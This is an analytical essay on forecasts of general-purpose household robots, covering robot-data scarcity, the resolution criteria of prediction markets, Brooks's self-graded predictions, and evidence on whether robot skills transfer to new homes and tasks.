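Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but that companies have far too little of it. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and took under a year to collect. At that rate, he says, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take 100,000 years.

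The first figure is easy to reproduce. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) puts the training text of a leading language model at around 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 11.5 trillion words, which would take almost exactly 100,000 years to read at 220 words a minute without stopping. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) gets only 20,000 years, mainly because it starts with less text but also because it assumes a faster reader, at 300 words a minute.

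The second figure is already out of date. Sawtell-Rickson reports that Nvidia trained a robot model on 40,000 hours of data, or about 4.6 years. This reduces the gap to roughly 22,000 to one, which is still enormous.

The weakest assumption is that collection will continue at the same rate. Suppose companies recorded one year of data in 2025 and then increased the amount by the same factor every year:

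| Growth in yearly collection | Year in which the total passes 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 2041 |
| Triples | 2036 |
| Grows tenfold | 2030 |

The gap of 100,000 years of data fits either a fast or a slow schedule, depending on how quickly collection grows. At 100,000 hours of practice a day, Tesla's planned academy would take 24 years to close the gap on its own. At Rintamaki's prices, collecting all the data through teleoperation would cost about $35 billion to $53 billion.

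Reading time may not be a sensible way to compare text with movement. LeCun counts bytes instead. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he says that all public internet text contains about as much information as a child sees in its first four years. If an hour of robot video holds about as much information as an hour of a child's vision, Nvidia's 40,000 hours already match that text. That can't be right either, since such robots still fail at simple chores and most of the bytes in a video are redundant. Neither reading time nor bytes measure how much a robot learns from an hour of practice, which we would need to know to estimate how long closing the data gap will take.

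Companies could also use data that doesn't come from robots. Goldberg notes that YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video, but says that software can't recover finger movements from it precisely enough. Simulation works well for walking and even backflips, but an error of less than a millimetre in simulating a grip can make a robot drop a glass of water. In It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, Chris Paxton replies that larger fleets and simulation could together close the gap much faster than Goldberg calculates. Fortune (2026) reports that Deepak Pathak of Skild hopes robots already at work will generate the data to improve the next model.

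Goldberg wants to do that too, but he would first use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell. His company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years' worth of data this way in four years, while its robots sorted more than 100 million packages. But nearly all of that data is about packages, so it won't teach a robot to make a bed.

### What should not happen by 2028 and 2030

Brooks and Hurst gave dates well after 2030, so their rows in the table follow fairly directly from what they said. LeCun and Goldberg did not, so their rows are inferences from their arguments. Moravec's paradox has no row because it implies no date.

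| Argument | Should not happen by the end of 2028 | Should not happen by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks on touch | A company makes a profit from humanoids doing work that needs even minimal dexterity | A robot on sale finds objects in a bag by feel as quickly as a person |
| Brooks on falls | A full-size walking robot of today's design gets certified to work among people without barriers | The same, unless someone invents a safer way to walk |
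| LeCun on methods | A VLA clears a table and loads a dishwasher in a new home without training for that job | VLAs do most household chores this way |
| Hurst on data | Adding data alone makes a robot reliable at most unfamiliar tasks | Robots do a wide range of useful housework unaided |
| Goldberg on the data gap | A policy trained on a few hundred thousand hours of robot data does most manual tasks | The same with a few million hours |

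If a wheeled robot with sensitive fingers and a world model could do most housework in 2030, that would show that the dates Brooks and Hurst gave were wrong, but it wouldn't refute LeCun's argument or Brooks's case against learning from cameras.

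## How forecasters have asked and answered robot questions

Brooks's prediction that robot dexterity will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036 would be hard to bet on. In his January 2026 scorecard, he added that dexterity "may improve markedly" in that time and still be pathetic.

A probability means little if the forecast event is vague, so forecasting websites try to prevent vagueness with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. For a robot that loads a dishwasher, the rules might specify how many kitchens it must work in, how many dishes it may break, who must confirm the result, and the deadline.

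Metaculus and Manifold host many of the public questions about robots. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities or ranges of dates, and the site combines them into a community estimate. When the question asks for a date, the estimate is a median, which means the community thinks the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

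### Dates from a few dozen people

The robot questions on Metaculus range from toys to childcare. Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* is about a machine that can build LEGO as well as a child of about five. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) is about one that anyone can buy and that can "reliably and safely change an infant human diaper unassisted". The question closest to the dispute over general-purpose robots is "When will a reliable and general household robot be developed?" Newer questions include Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, posted by the user exmateriae. *Questions by exmateriae* also lists questions about assembling IKEA furniture and building a small house. Brackets in the table give the date of each estimate.

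| What a robot would have to do | Earlier median | Latest median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build LEGO like a kindergartner | September 2026 (December 2024) | March 2027 (autumn 2025) | 219 |
| Build IKEA furniture | – | November 2029 (October 2026) | 32 |
| Build a personal computer | August 2030 (June 2026) | February 2030 (October 2026) | 23 |
| Do household chores reliably | – | August 2032 (autumn 2025) | 53 |
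| Build a small house | – | August 2032 (October 2026) | 16 |
| Change a nappy | June 2040 (October 2024) | July 2041 (autumn 2025) | 18 |

As a group, the 53 Metaculus forecasters were unsure when a household robot would arrive. Their median date, August 2032, falls between the fast and slow schedules, but they gave a 25% chance of arrival before late April 2029 and a 25% chance of arrival after June 2038. Spreading the remaining probability evenly on either side of the median gives about a 38% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 27% for 2031 through 2035, and 35% for 2036 or later, so the group gave the two schedules almost equal weight.

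Some of these groups hardly change from year to year. The nappy question had 17 forecasters in October 2024 and 18 in autumn 2025. According to Metaculus, the middle half of their probability in 2024 ran from 2033 to 2060, so a 13-month shift in the median means very little. The nine-year gap between the nappy robot and the household robot does make sense, because a company might sell a robot that drops one plate in a thousand, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that handles babies.

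The LEGO question has more than ten times as many forecasters, but many of their forecasts look stale. In autumn 2025, they still put a 25% chance on dates before 28 April 2025, which had already passed. At the end of 2024, they had likewise put a 25% chance on dates before mid-June 2024. The most likely explanation is that many people forecast years ago and never came back. If so, the median is a poor guide to what people who follow robotics now think.

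Several robot forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The forecast date for building a computer moved six months earlier between June and October 2026. A larger change occurred on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, about a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Its probability rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, when it had 112 forecasters. The site's listed reasons for a higher estimate include Chinese mass production, a new model from Physical Intelligence, and "Resolution criteria uncertainties". Some forecasters seem to expect whoever resolves the question to apply the criteria generously. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, so the outcome depends mostly on what counts as learning a task from video.

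In October 2025, 161 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave a median date of May 2029 for "Tesla Bots" becoming available to US consumers, with a 25% chance before July 2027. Those forecasts imply a chance of roughly 30% by the end of 2027, the deadline Musk gave for Optimus in Davos three months later.

### One household market, clause by clause

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI timelines, posted the question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* on Manifold, with very detailed rules and a deadline of 1 January 2030. The price rose from about 40% in August 2024 to 67% in mid-January 2025. It had fallen to 52% by July and stood at 49% on 16 December 2025, with 640 traders. One trader asked why the price had not gone up over the past year, and another replied that "timelines have extended in general". If that is right, the price was following opinion about AI as a whole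 more than the progress of robots.

Around the same time, the Metaculus forecast implied only about a 30% chance of a household robot by the end of 2029. The two questions have almost identical titles, so either their rules or their forecasters must differ in important ways. A few large bets can also hold a Manifold price in place. In late 2025, one Manifold trader was offering to buy 10,000 mana (the site's play currency) of "yes" at 46%, while another was still confident but had run out of funds.

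Barnett's rules first require the robot to operate in "a variety of residential environments", without specifying how many homes, and to manoeuvre through "multi-level spaces". If this means climbing stairs, the rules exclude a wheeled robot that does every chore perfectly on one floor.

The robot must then be proficient in "at least 5 of these complete chores", which are listed in six groups: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, houseplants and pets. If each group is one chore, the robot can skip only one of them. But if each task inside a group counts, a good cleaning robot would pass, because vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying already make five.

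People can disagree about the groups themselves. After Figure released its third humanoid, one trader thought ironing was the only laundry task that nobody had yet shown a robot doing at least partly. Another was unconvinced because the evidence was a polished, edited video.

The robot must also adapt to a household's routines and respond to "verbal and non-verbal cues" from the people who live there. The rules set no standard for this requirement, so almost any robot that takes spoken instructions could arguably meet it.

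The rules are more specific about speed and quality. The robot's results must be at least as good as those of most humans, and it may take up to five times as long as the average human. According to Epoch AI, robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than humans, so some already meet the time limit.

The robot may fail no more than 5% of the time, where a failure is an error that a human would have to fix for the chore to be done even minimally well. In a home with three chores a day, a 5% failure rate would mean about one call for help a week. This is the clearest clause in the market, but it sets no minimum number of runs. A robot that failed 10% of the time would have about a 39% chance of failing at most once in 20 runs, and so could seem to meet the standard. The rules also require a "low rate" of damage but don't give a number, so a robot that finished the washing-up but broke a glass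 every week might still qualify.

Barnett wants evidence from real homes, in the form of "independent reviews, testimonials, or high-quality case studies." Any one of these would do, so testimonials from a few happy customers might be enough. Traders disagreed about whether there have to be customers. One thought "satisfaction among users" implied a robot for sale or lease. Another replied that the users only had to be people other than the developer, and that the rules contain no price limit. On that reading, a million-dollar prototype in a handful of homes could settle the market. Barnett says he will use his discretion, possibly after consulting experts.

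On the loosest reading, a robot that slowly cleans floors and surfaces in several homes would be enough. The strictest reading requires a robot that can climb stairs, iron shirts, cook dinner and groom a pet, which could come many years later. A price near 50% reflects both traders' views about robots and their guesses about which reading Barnett will choose. Even the strictest reading covers only housework, whereas the fast schedule includes much factory and warehouse work.

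In 2022, Barnett and a colleague included a narrower household task in a public offer to bet against people who expected very capable AI soon. A robot would have to "reliably" wash dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, without breaking any and in less than 120% of the average human time. The speed limit is precise, but the offer doesn't put a number on "reliably" or specify how many dishes the robot has to handle without a breakage, so a robot that broke one plate in 10,000 would pass most tests but fail if the test were long enough.

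Someone who worked with robots replied that this would not happen by 2026 or by 2030. He called the speed requirement particularly harsh, and said his answer for 2030 would be yes if that requirement were dropped and the dishwasher were known in advance. His forecast therefore depended on two details that a headline about "dishwashing robots by 2030" would leave out. He also doubted that AI would score 90% on a well-known set of maths problems by 2030. Language models have long since done that, while his caution about robots has held up better so far.

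### Events that one demonstration could settle

By far the most popular question involving a robot is about AI in general. Around 1,900 people have forecast when a single AI system will pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do very well in tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot that builds a model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the rules from Metaculus, which require the system to "satisfactorily assemble" a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, given suitable hardware and instructions written for people.

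The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved by more than two years in each direction. It was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 by August 2025, and April 2033 by February 2026. It then moved earlier, to February 2033 in June 2026 and November 2030 later that year.

All the conditions have to be met, so the forecasters should expect the robotic one to be met no later than the full set. Taken at face value, the latest median suggests at least an even chance that a robot will build the car by November 2030. But "a single demonstration" is enough under the rules, so a robot that succeeded on its fiftieth attempt, in a laboratory arranged by its makers, would qualify. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets all the criteria is also enough, so nobody else may need to see the robot succeed. The date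 is therefore at most a forecast of the first demonstration.

The rules may also have changed while people were forecasting. The Manifold version requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test and an average of 90%. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which reproduces the Metaculus page from February 2026, includes only the average requirement. The difference doesn't affect the model car task, but people who forecast in different years may have been answering slightly different questions under the same title.

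Smaller questions have the same weakness. Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox* is about assembling a LEGO set of more than 5,000 pieces in one continuous attempt. A video from the manufacturer can settle it, and only four people had traded. Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* stood at 40% in November 2025 with 55 traders. Its rules count a robot that engineers trained specifically to build IKEA furniture, even if it doesn't need the printed instructions, so a "yes" might show no transfer. The title sets the deadline "before 2030", but the rules refer to what robots can do in December 2030, a difference of about a year that matters a lot if progress is rapid.

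Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* has better rules. It requires a robot to cook at least 20 dishes from ordinary cookbooks in at least three kitchens it did not see in training. The robot may spend up to a week learning where things are, must take no more than 130% of a professional cook's time, and may fail at no more than 1% of dishes. In September 2025 the price was 24%, about half that of Barnett's market, though only 12 traders had taken part.

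Even here, 20 dishes are too few to show that a robot fails at fewer than one in a hundred. If the robot cooks each dish once, a single failure would put its failure rate at 5%, so it would have to get all 20 right. A robot with a true failure rate of 5% would do that 36% of the time.

### Surveys, banks and investors

Expert surveys have asked much less about robots than about software. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a long list of milestones. A few were physical, such as assembling a LEGO set and folding laundry as well and as fast as a worker in a clothing shop. The median answer for laundry implied a date of about 2022. That forecast was several years too early. Gobano's towel-folding robot still works at 68% of human speed, by the company's figures, and it doesn't fold shirts.

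When people later checked the forecasts from the 2016 survey, they disagreed about whether software milestones such as writing good Python code had been met. AI could do the task, but the question had required a particular kind of neural network to do it in a particular way. If scorers went by the literal wording, a forecast could be marked wrong even though AI had gained the ability.

Banks forecast sales instead. Rzeczpospolita reported in October 2026 that Goldman Sachs now expects companies to ship 6.5 million humanoids a year by 2035, up from its earlier forecast of 1.38 million. The bank values that market at $138 billion, or about $21,000 per robot. Companies shipped around 21,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, so the old forecast implied growth of about 52% a year for ten years and the new one implies about 77%. Small changes in the assumed growth rate greatly change a ten-year forecast,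 which is a reason to treat both figures as rough.

If shipments grew 77% every year, manufacturers would have shipped about 15 million humanoids by the end of 2035. Musk's prediction of at least a billion robots by 2036 is more than 60 times as high. At the same growth rate, total shipments of all kinds of humanoids would be under 900,000 by the end of 2030. Yet in October 2025, the 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million sales for domestic tasks alone by then. Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus round had expected 4.7 million. Goldman may expect a different path to its 2035 total, but its forecast is hard to reconcile with Metaculus'. Neither forecast covers whether the robots can work unaided, and a teleoperated humanoid sold to a household would count toward both.

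State of AI, an annual report on the industry, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find products that customers wanted. Instead, investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion, at a valuation 15 times that of its previous round. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* counts the prediction as a miss and explains that the prediction had combined two questions, whether humanoids would work commercially and whether investors would keep funding them. Investors were betting that robots might become a huge business later, so they did not need to see working products first.

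This is an unusually clear admission, but the miss does little to support the fast schedule, because the doubts about whether customers could use humanoids may still turn out to be right. Two of the newer Metaculus questions are also about money: how many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion, and whether anyone will launch a $500 billion project to manufacture robots. A high count or a launch would be good evidence of investors' enthusiasm, but weaker evidence that robots can do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

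### How Brooks grades his predictions

Brooks has one of the longest public forecasting records in robotics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. Most are dated "no earlier than" a given year, and others "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. When each date comes up, he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He says he has left the original wording unchanged.

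In the summer of 2026, Brooks graded seven of his 2018 predictions before their dates, including two about robots (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He graded both early because he had seen no real progress in more than eight of the ten years. According to Brooks, nobody has solidly demonstrated even one of the care tasks, and delivery robots still rely on a person at each end and a remote operator.

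These grades are probably right, because a care robot that doesn't work repeatedly in a laboratory in mid-2026 is very unlikely to be in use by the end of 2027. But people who believe in the fast schedule expect progress to speed up during those 18 months, and Brooks gained little by grading early.

A larger problem is that "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, especially if the forecaster chooses a late date. If the care robot arrived in 2060, "no earlier than 2028" would still count as accurate. The predictions were bolder in 2018, when Brooks recalls that many readers thought him very pessimistic, so his record is a fair reply to the hype of that time. It is much weaker evidence that he knows when robots will arrive, since he admits that the care robot is "much, much further away" than 2028.

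Brooks doesn't always read these predictions the same way. In 2018 he wrote that a robot able to get around almost any American home would go on sale no earlier than 2030. He now says this prediction is "in real danger" because nobody has shown such a robot in a laboratory. By his own definition, the lack of progress makes the prediction safer. He seems to be treating 2030 as his estimate of when the robot would arrive, and by that stricter standard several of his "accurate" predictions were too optimistic.

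The summer review has another inconsistency. Brooks introduces his two early grades on spaceflight by saying that events had guaranteed his predictions were correct. But one prediction was that tourist flights to the edge of space would happen more than once a week by 2026. They won't, and a few paragraphs later he says he was too optimistic.

Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, is the hardest test of whether Brooks grades his own predictions fairly. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers in five major cities with nobody in the driver's seat. That January, Brooks had introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what companies had promised. He puts Waymo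 in this category and still claims his prediction was accurate.

His reason is that people help the cars. Customer agents take reports of faults, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some stopped to ask a human for confirmation. The requests piled up and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks points out that "self driving" originally meant having no driver, either on board or remote. He contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots from his own company, Robust AI, which work without remote operators.

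This is a serious argument, but the prediction said "driverless", and most people would use that word for a taxi with an empty driver's seat. Remote staff who give a car guidance on request also do much less than drive it. Most importantly, Brooks introduced the category seven years after making the prediction, when Waymo's success had already put the prediction in doubt.

He has since applied a looser rule to another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the largest US cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote human help as driverless, but not cars with a safety driver. This makes the prediction easier to disprove, but only slightly, because Waymo was aiming for ten cities in 2026 and would have needed to expand fivefold in 2027. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 prediction, Waymo would seem to have beaten it by about seven years, and he would have to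 mark himself as too pessimistic.

A similar dispute is likely over home robots. Suppose a company sells one that calls a remote worker for help with one chore in 30. It would meet the 5% limit in Barnett's market, and many owners would probably call it autonomous, but it would fail the standard that Brooks applied to Waymo's taxis.

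## Whether skills carry over to new homes and objects

A robot that needed remote help with only one chore in 30 in a home its makers had never seen would already have overcome a large difficulty. People who believe the fast schedule expect skills learned in some homes to carry over to most others within a few years, while those who believe the slow schedule tend to think robots will keep failing with new objects and tasks until someone collects data on them.

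### Fourteen tasks and five grades

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they took the robot that did it best, regardless of its shape, and reviewed the evidence on its success rate, speed, cost and how well its skills carried over to new settings. They left out robots that follow a script or have a remote operator.

They used five grades. "Early research stage" means robots have done only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means real use on a small scale, and "production deployment" means commercial use that has proved its value and meets the field's safety and quality standards.

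| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots had plugged cables into open ports, but not inside a cramped case |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks while a human did the screwing |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots had used keys and put away earphones, but slowly and without transfer |
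| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A robot was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Robots do this in working warehouses, over 99% reliably |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No general robot had made pasta or a salad, or learned new recipes from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
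| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Several robots had done parts of the job, but none had done all of it |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Success was 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | One robot had done every part in new homes, though often not at the first try |
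| Carry a person through a building | Pilot deployment | Robotic wheelchairs carry passengers at an airport, but on mapped routes |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Robots serve paying customers in small zones |
| Navigate underwater | Production deployment | Several companies' vehicles do inspections commercially |

Warehouse picking got the top grade, even though the robots handle thousands of kinds of objects, from books to bags of sweets, because the building stays the same and its owner can arrange it around the robot. Bedrooms differ from home to home, and nobody will rebuild one to suit a robot. Tidying a bedroom still came only two grades lower, because a robot had done it in unfamiliar homes and because a robot that makes a mistake, such as dropping a shirt, can usually try again.

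Mistakes in cooking are harder to correct, because cooked food can't be made raw again. Cooking also involves many steps, and in the most capable demonstrations humans had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Furniture assembly requires tools, parts of many shapes and a long plan. The robot in the best demonstration could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for it to hold.

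Rivière and Denain concluded that transfer is the main bottleneck. Speed matters less, because a robot that takes three times as long as a person can make up for it by working 20 hours a day. Most demonstrations featured robots trained on one task in one setting, which can be enough for a factory but not for a home, where people buy new pans and move the furniture. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has explicitly shown it.

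The grades are hard to compare because the tasks differ in how much they require robots to handle something new. The cooking task required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and the furniture task required a model the robot had never trained on. Sorting packages had no such condition. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that they set a harder standard for cooking, so the gap between the grades partly reflects how they worded the tasks. And because they judged the best robot for each task, even 14 top grades could go to 14 specialised robots, none of them general-purpose.

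### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

The robot that tidied bedrooms used π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe training it partly on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in around 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots and from images and text on the web, among other sources.

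They then took the robots to three homes that were not in the training data. In each, a robot had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in the sink, with ten trials per task. It got a general command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and worked out the steps itself. The company reported consistent success, but scored the trials roughly by the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes would get about 50% without finishing the task.

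In a second, more informative experiment, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data constant, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes, so being in an unfamiliar home barely hurt performance on these chores. This is good evidence for the fast schedule. Collecting varied data also seems affordable. Four hundred hours across 104 locations is about four hours each, so at Rintamaki's prices, recordings from ten times as many homes would cost around $160,000 to $240,000.

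But the robot had already practised all of these chores in other rooms. Matching a model that trained in the test homes also doesn't show that the robot did the chores well, because both could fail often. When the researchers asked for particular objects, success improved more slowly for kinds of object missing from the training data. Unfamiliar drawer handles were a persistent problem, and the robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

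Physical Intelligence used its next model, π0.6, to show a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home, according to Rivière and Denain. This extended the evidence of transfer to more objects, but only for one chore. A variant the company released in November 2025 also learned from its own practice, but this was meant to make it faster and more successful, not to help it handle new homes or objects.

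### The air fryer

Transfer to new tasks is harder. A cook who knows how to open drawers and pick up vegetables can usually work out how to use an air fryer without a lesson. With π0.7, released in April 2026, the company tried to get a robot to combine known skills in this way.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made several false starts, did part of the task and never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken instructions so that it could replace the person. With the second model instructing it, the robot did about as well as it had with a human coach.

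So the movements transferred better than the planning. Even with the planning supplied, this is progress, because nobody had to demonstrate the task by teleoperation, which takes much more work than talking. But someone still had to teach the robot this task, and an owner would not want to coach it through every new appliance.

It is also uncertain how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings of robots pushing an air fryer's basket around or closed, and some relevant data in a public dataset. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they have too much training data to be certain which tasks the model has never seen. They argue that whether a skill is wholly new or a mixture of old ones matters little in practice, as long as the robot can do what its owner asks. That is reasonable for an owner, but a forecaster needs to know how far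 beyond its training data a robot can go by combining old skills, because a robot that can only handle tasks close to that data will fail at many ordinary requests.

Two of their other tests are harder to explain by hidden examples. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the opposite, π0.7 was much better than earlier models at throwing away the dishes, which suggests that it was following the instruction and not just copying its training data. They also had it fold T-shirts with a large industrial robot for which they had no laundry data, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, managed 80.6%. The operators made only 30 attempts between them, too few to establish that the model is as good as they are. (30 attempts can't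 produce exactly 80.6%, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) But the test does show that a fairly delicate skill can transfer to a very different body.

Overall, Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and are 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The upper figure is not directly comparable to Wang's threshold of 80% of requests in 80% of unfamiliar settings, because Wang meant whatever people happened to ask for, while Physical Intelligence chose its own tasks, including very short ones such as pressing down the plunger of a coffee pot.

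They also tested π0.7 on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, and measured the share of individual instructions the robot followed. A robot that followed 90% of instructions would complete a sequence of five without a mistake only 59% of the time.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, goes further. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, he says that once a model starts recombining skills, its abilities grow faster than its data. In the published experiments, removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This suggests that variety matters, but it doesn't show how fast abilities will grow. If variety matters this much, Goldberg's count of hours is a poor guide to how soon robots will have enough data.

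### What has changed since February

π0.7 made one of the reasons in the table partly out of date, because it can take an old rubbish bag out of an indoor bin and fit a new one. But in these tests it left the old bag on the floor instead of carrying it outside. It can also peel vegetables and slice a courgette, work that humans had done in the best earlier cooking demonstrations, but that is a long way from making pasta or learning a new recipe. The grades for rubbish and cooking probably still hold. Tau's cleaning service would move housework up to "pilot deployment" if its robots worked alone, but technicians supply most of the direction. None of the six household grades has clearly changed. The grades are broad enough to hide a lot of progress, though, so this is only weak evidence for the slow schedule.

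Physical Intelligence designed, ran and scored all the π tests described above. It took some care, for instance by training π0.7 without recordings of earlier robots attempting the transfer tests, and it published failures as well as successes. But outsiders have checked very little. Rivière and Denain relied on the company's own claims about new homes. One customer, which uses the models to pack orders, says success rates and speed have improved with each generation. But its statement appears on Physical Intelligence's website, concerns models with extra training for that job, and mentions a remote team that steps in when robots need help.

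Independent checks should now become easier. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside users, who can run them on their own robots. But many users will probably train the models on their own tasks first, as the company invites them to do, and their results will then provide little evidence of how a model performs on tasks it wasn't trained on.

### The Humanoid Olympics

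Physical Intelligence has also attempted a test set by someone else, Holson's Humanoid Olympics. It has five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The tasks include opening a door with a round knob, frying an egg and getting it onto a plate, and buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes how Holson demonstrated the tasks himself. He thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away.

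In the attempt that Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025, its robots did the gold task in three categories and the silver in the other two. They were physically unable to do the other two gold tasks, although a metal tool would have made one possible. The company had trained its latest model further on each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. The robots succeeded 52% of the time but completed 72% of a task on average, so a robot can look much better when scorers give credit for steps, as they did with π0.5.

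Holson published the list of Olympics tasks in advance, and the company collected data on them before attempting them. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter post, quotes the company's reasons for calling the Olympics a good test of general ability: the company had not chosen the tasks, they were varied, and no robot had done them before. This reasoning would be convincing if the tasks had been new to the robots on the day of the test.

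The company measured how quickly its model can learn a given task. Nine hours of data would cost $360 to $540 at Rintamaki's prices. A factory would pay that for a job that runs all year, but a household would not pay it for every new lock and gadget.

Once a company has trained on a task, that task is also useless for testing transfer in its later models. π0.7 can make the Olympic peanut butter sandwich with no extra training, but its training data already included sandwich-making. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* warns that popular benchmarks lose some of their value because people start to cheat, but the sandwich task lost its value as a test of transfer without any cheating. Holson's harder list from January 2026 will lose its value in the same way if companies collect data on bed-making and hammering.

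### Where the 12% figure comes from

In April 2026, news reports gave a much more discouraging figure, saying that humanoid robots fail at 88% of household tasks. Their source was Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI. Ticong explains in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) that the figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, on which the top team fully completed 12.4% of tasks.

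BEHAVIOR-1K tests robots in simulation rather than in real homes, and its score gives no credit for partial success. A simulated robot that puts away nine plates out of ten fails the task, but it would score about 90% under the rubric for π0.5. The 12.4% score therefore can't be compared directly with Physical Intelligence's results, and it doesn't show that robots fail at 88% of chores.

The AI Index compares this figure with an 89.4% success rate on RLBench, another simulated benchmark with simpler tasks. The length of the tasks could explain much of the gap. A robot that succeeds at 89.4% of short tasks would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time. The household figure therefore probably reflects mistakes accumulating over a long chore as much as trouble carrying skills over to unfamiliar surroundings.

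### A test that would settle it

The missing evidence is a trial in which outsiders choose the homes and the tasks, and the company learns neither until it has finished training the model. The robot would get an ordinary request, without coaching or teleoperation, and use whatever pans and cupboards it found. Scorers would count every attempt and give credit only for finished chores. The trial should include both chores the model has practised elsewhere and chores that are new to it, because the π results suggest that doing a familiar chore in a new home is a very different problem from doing a new chore.

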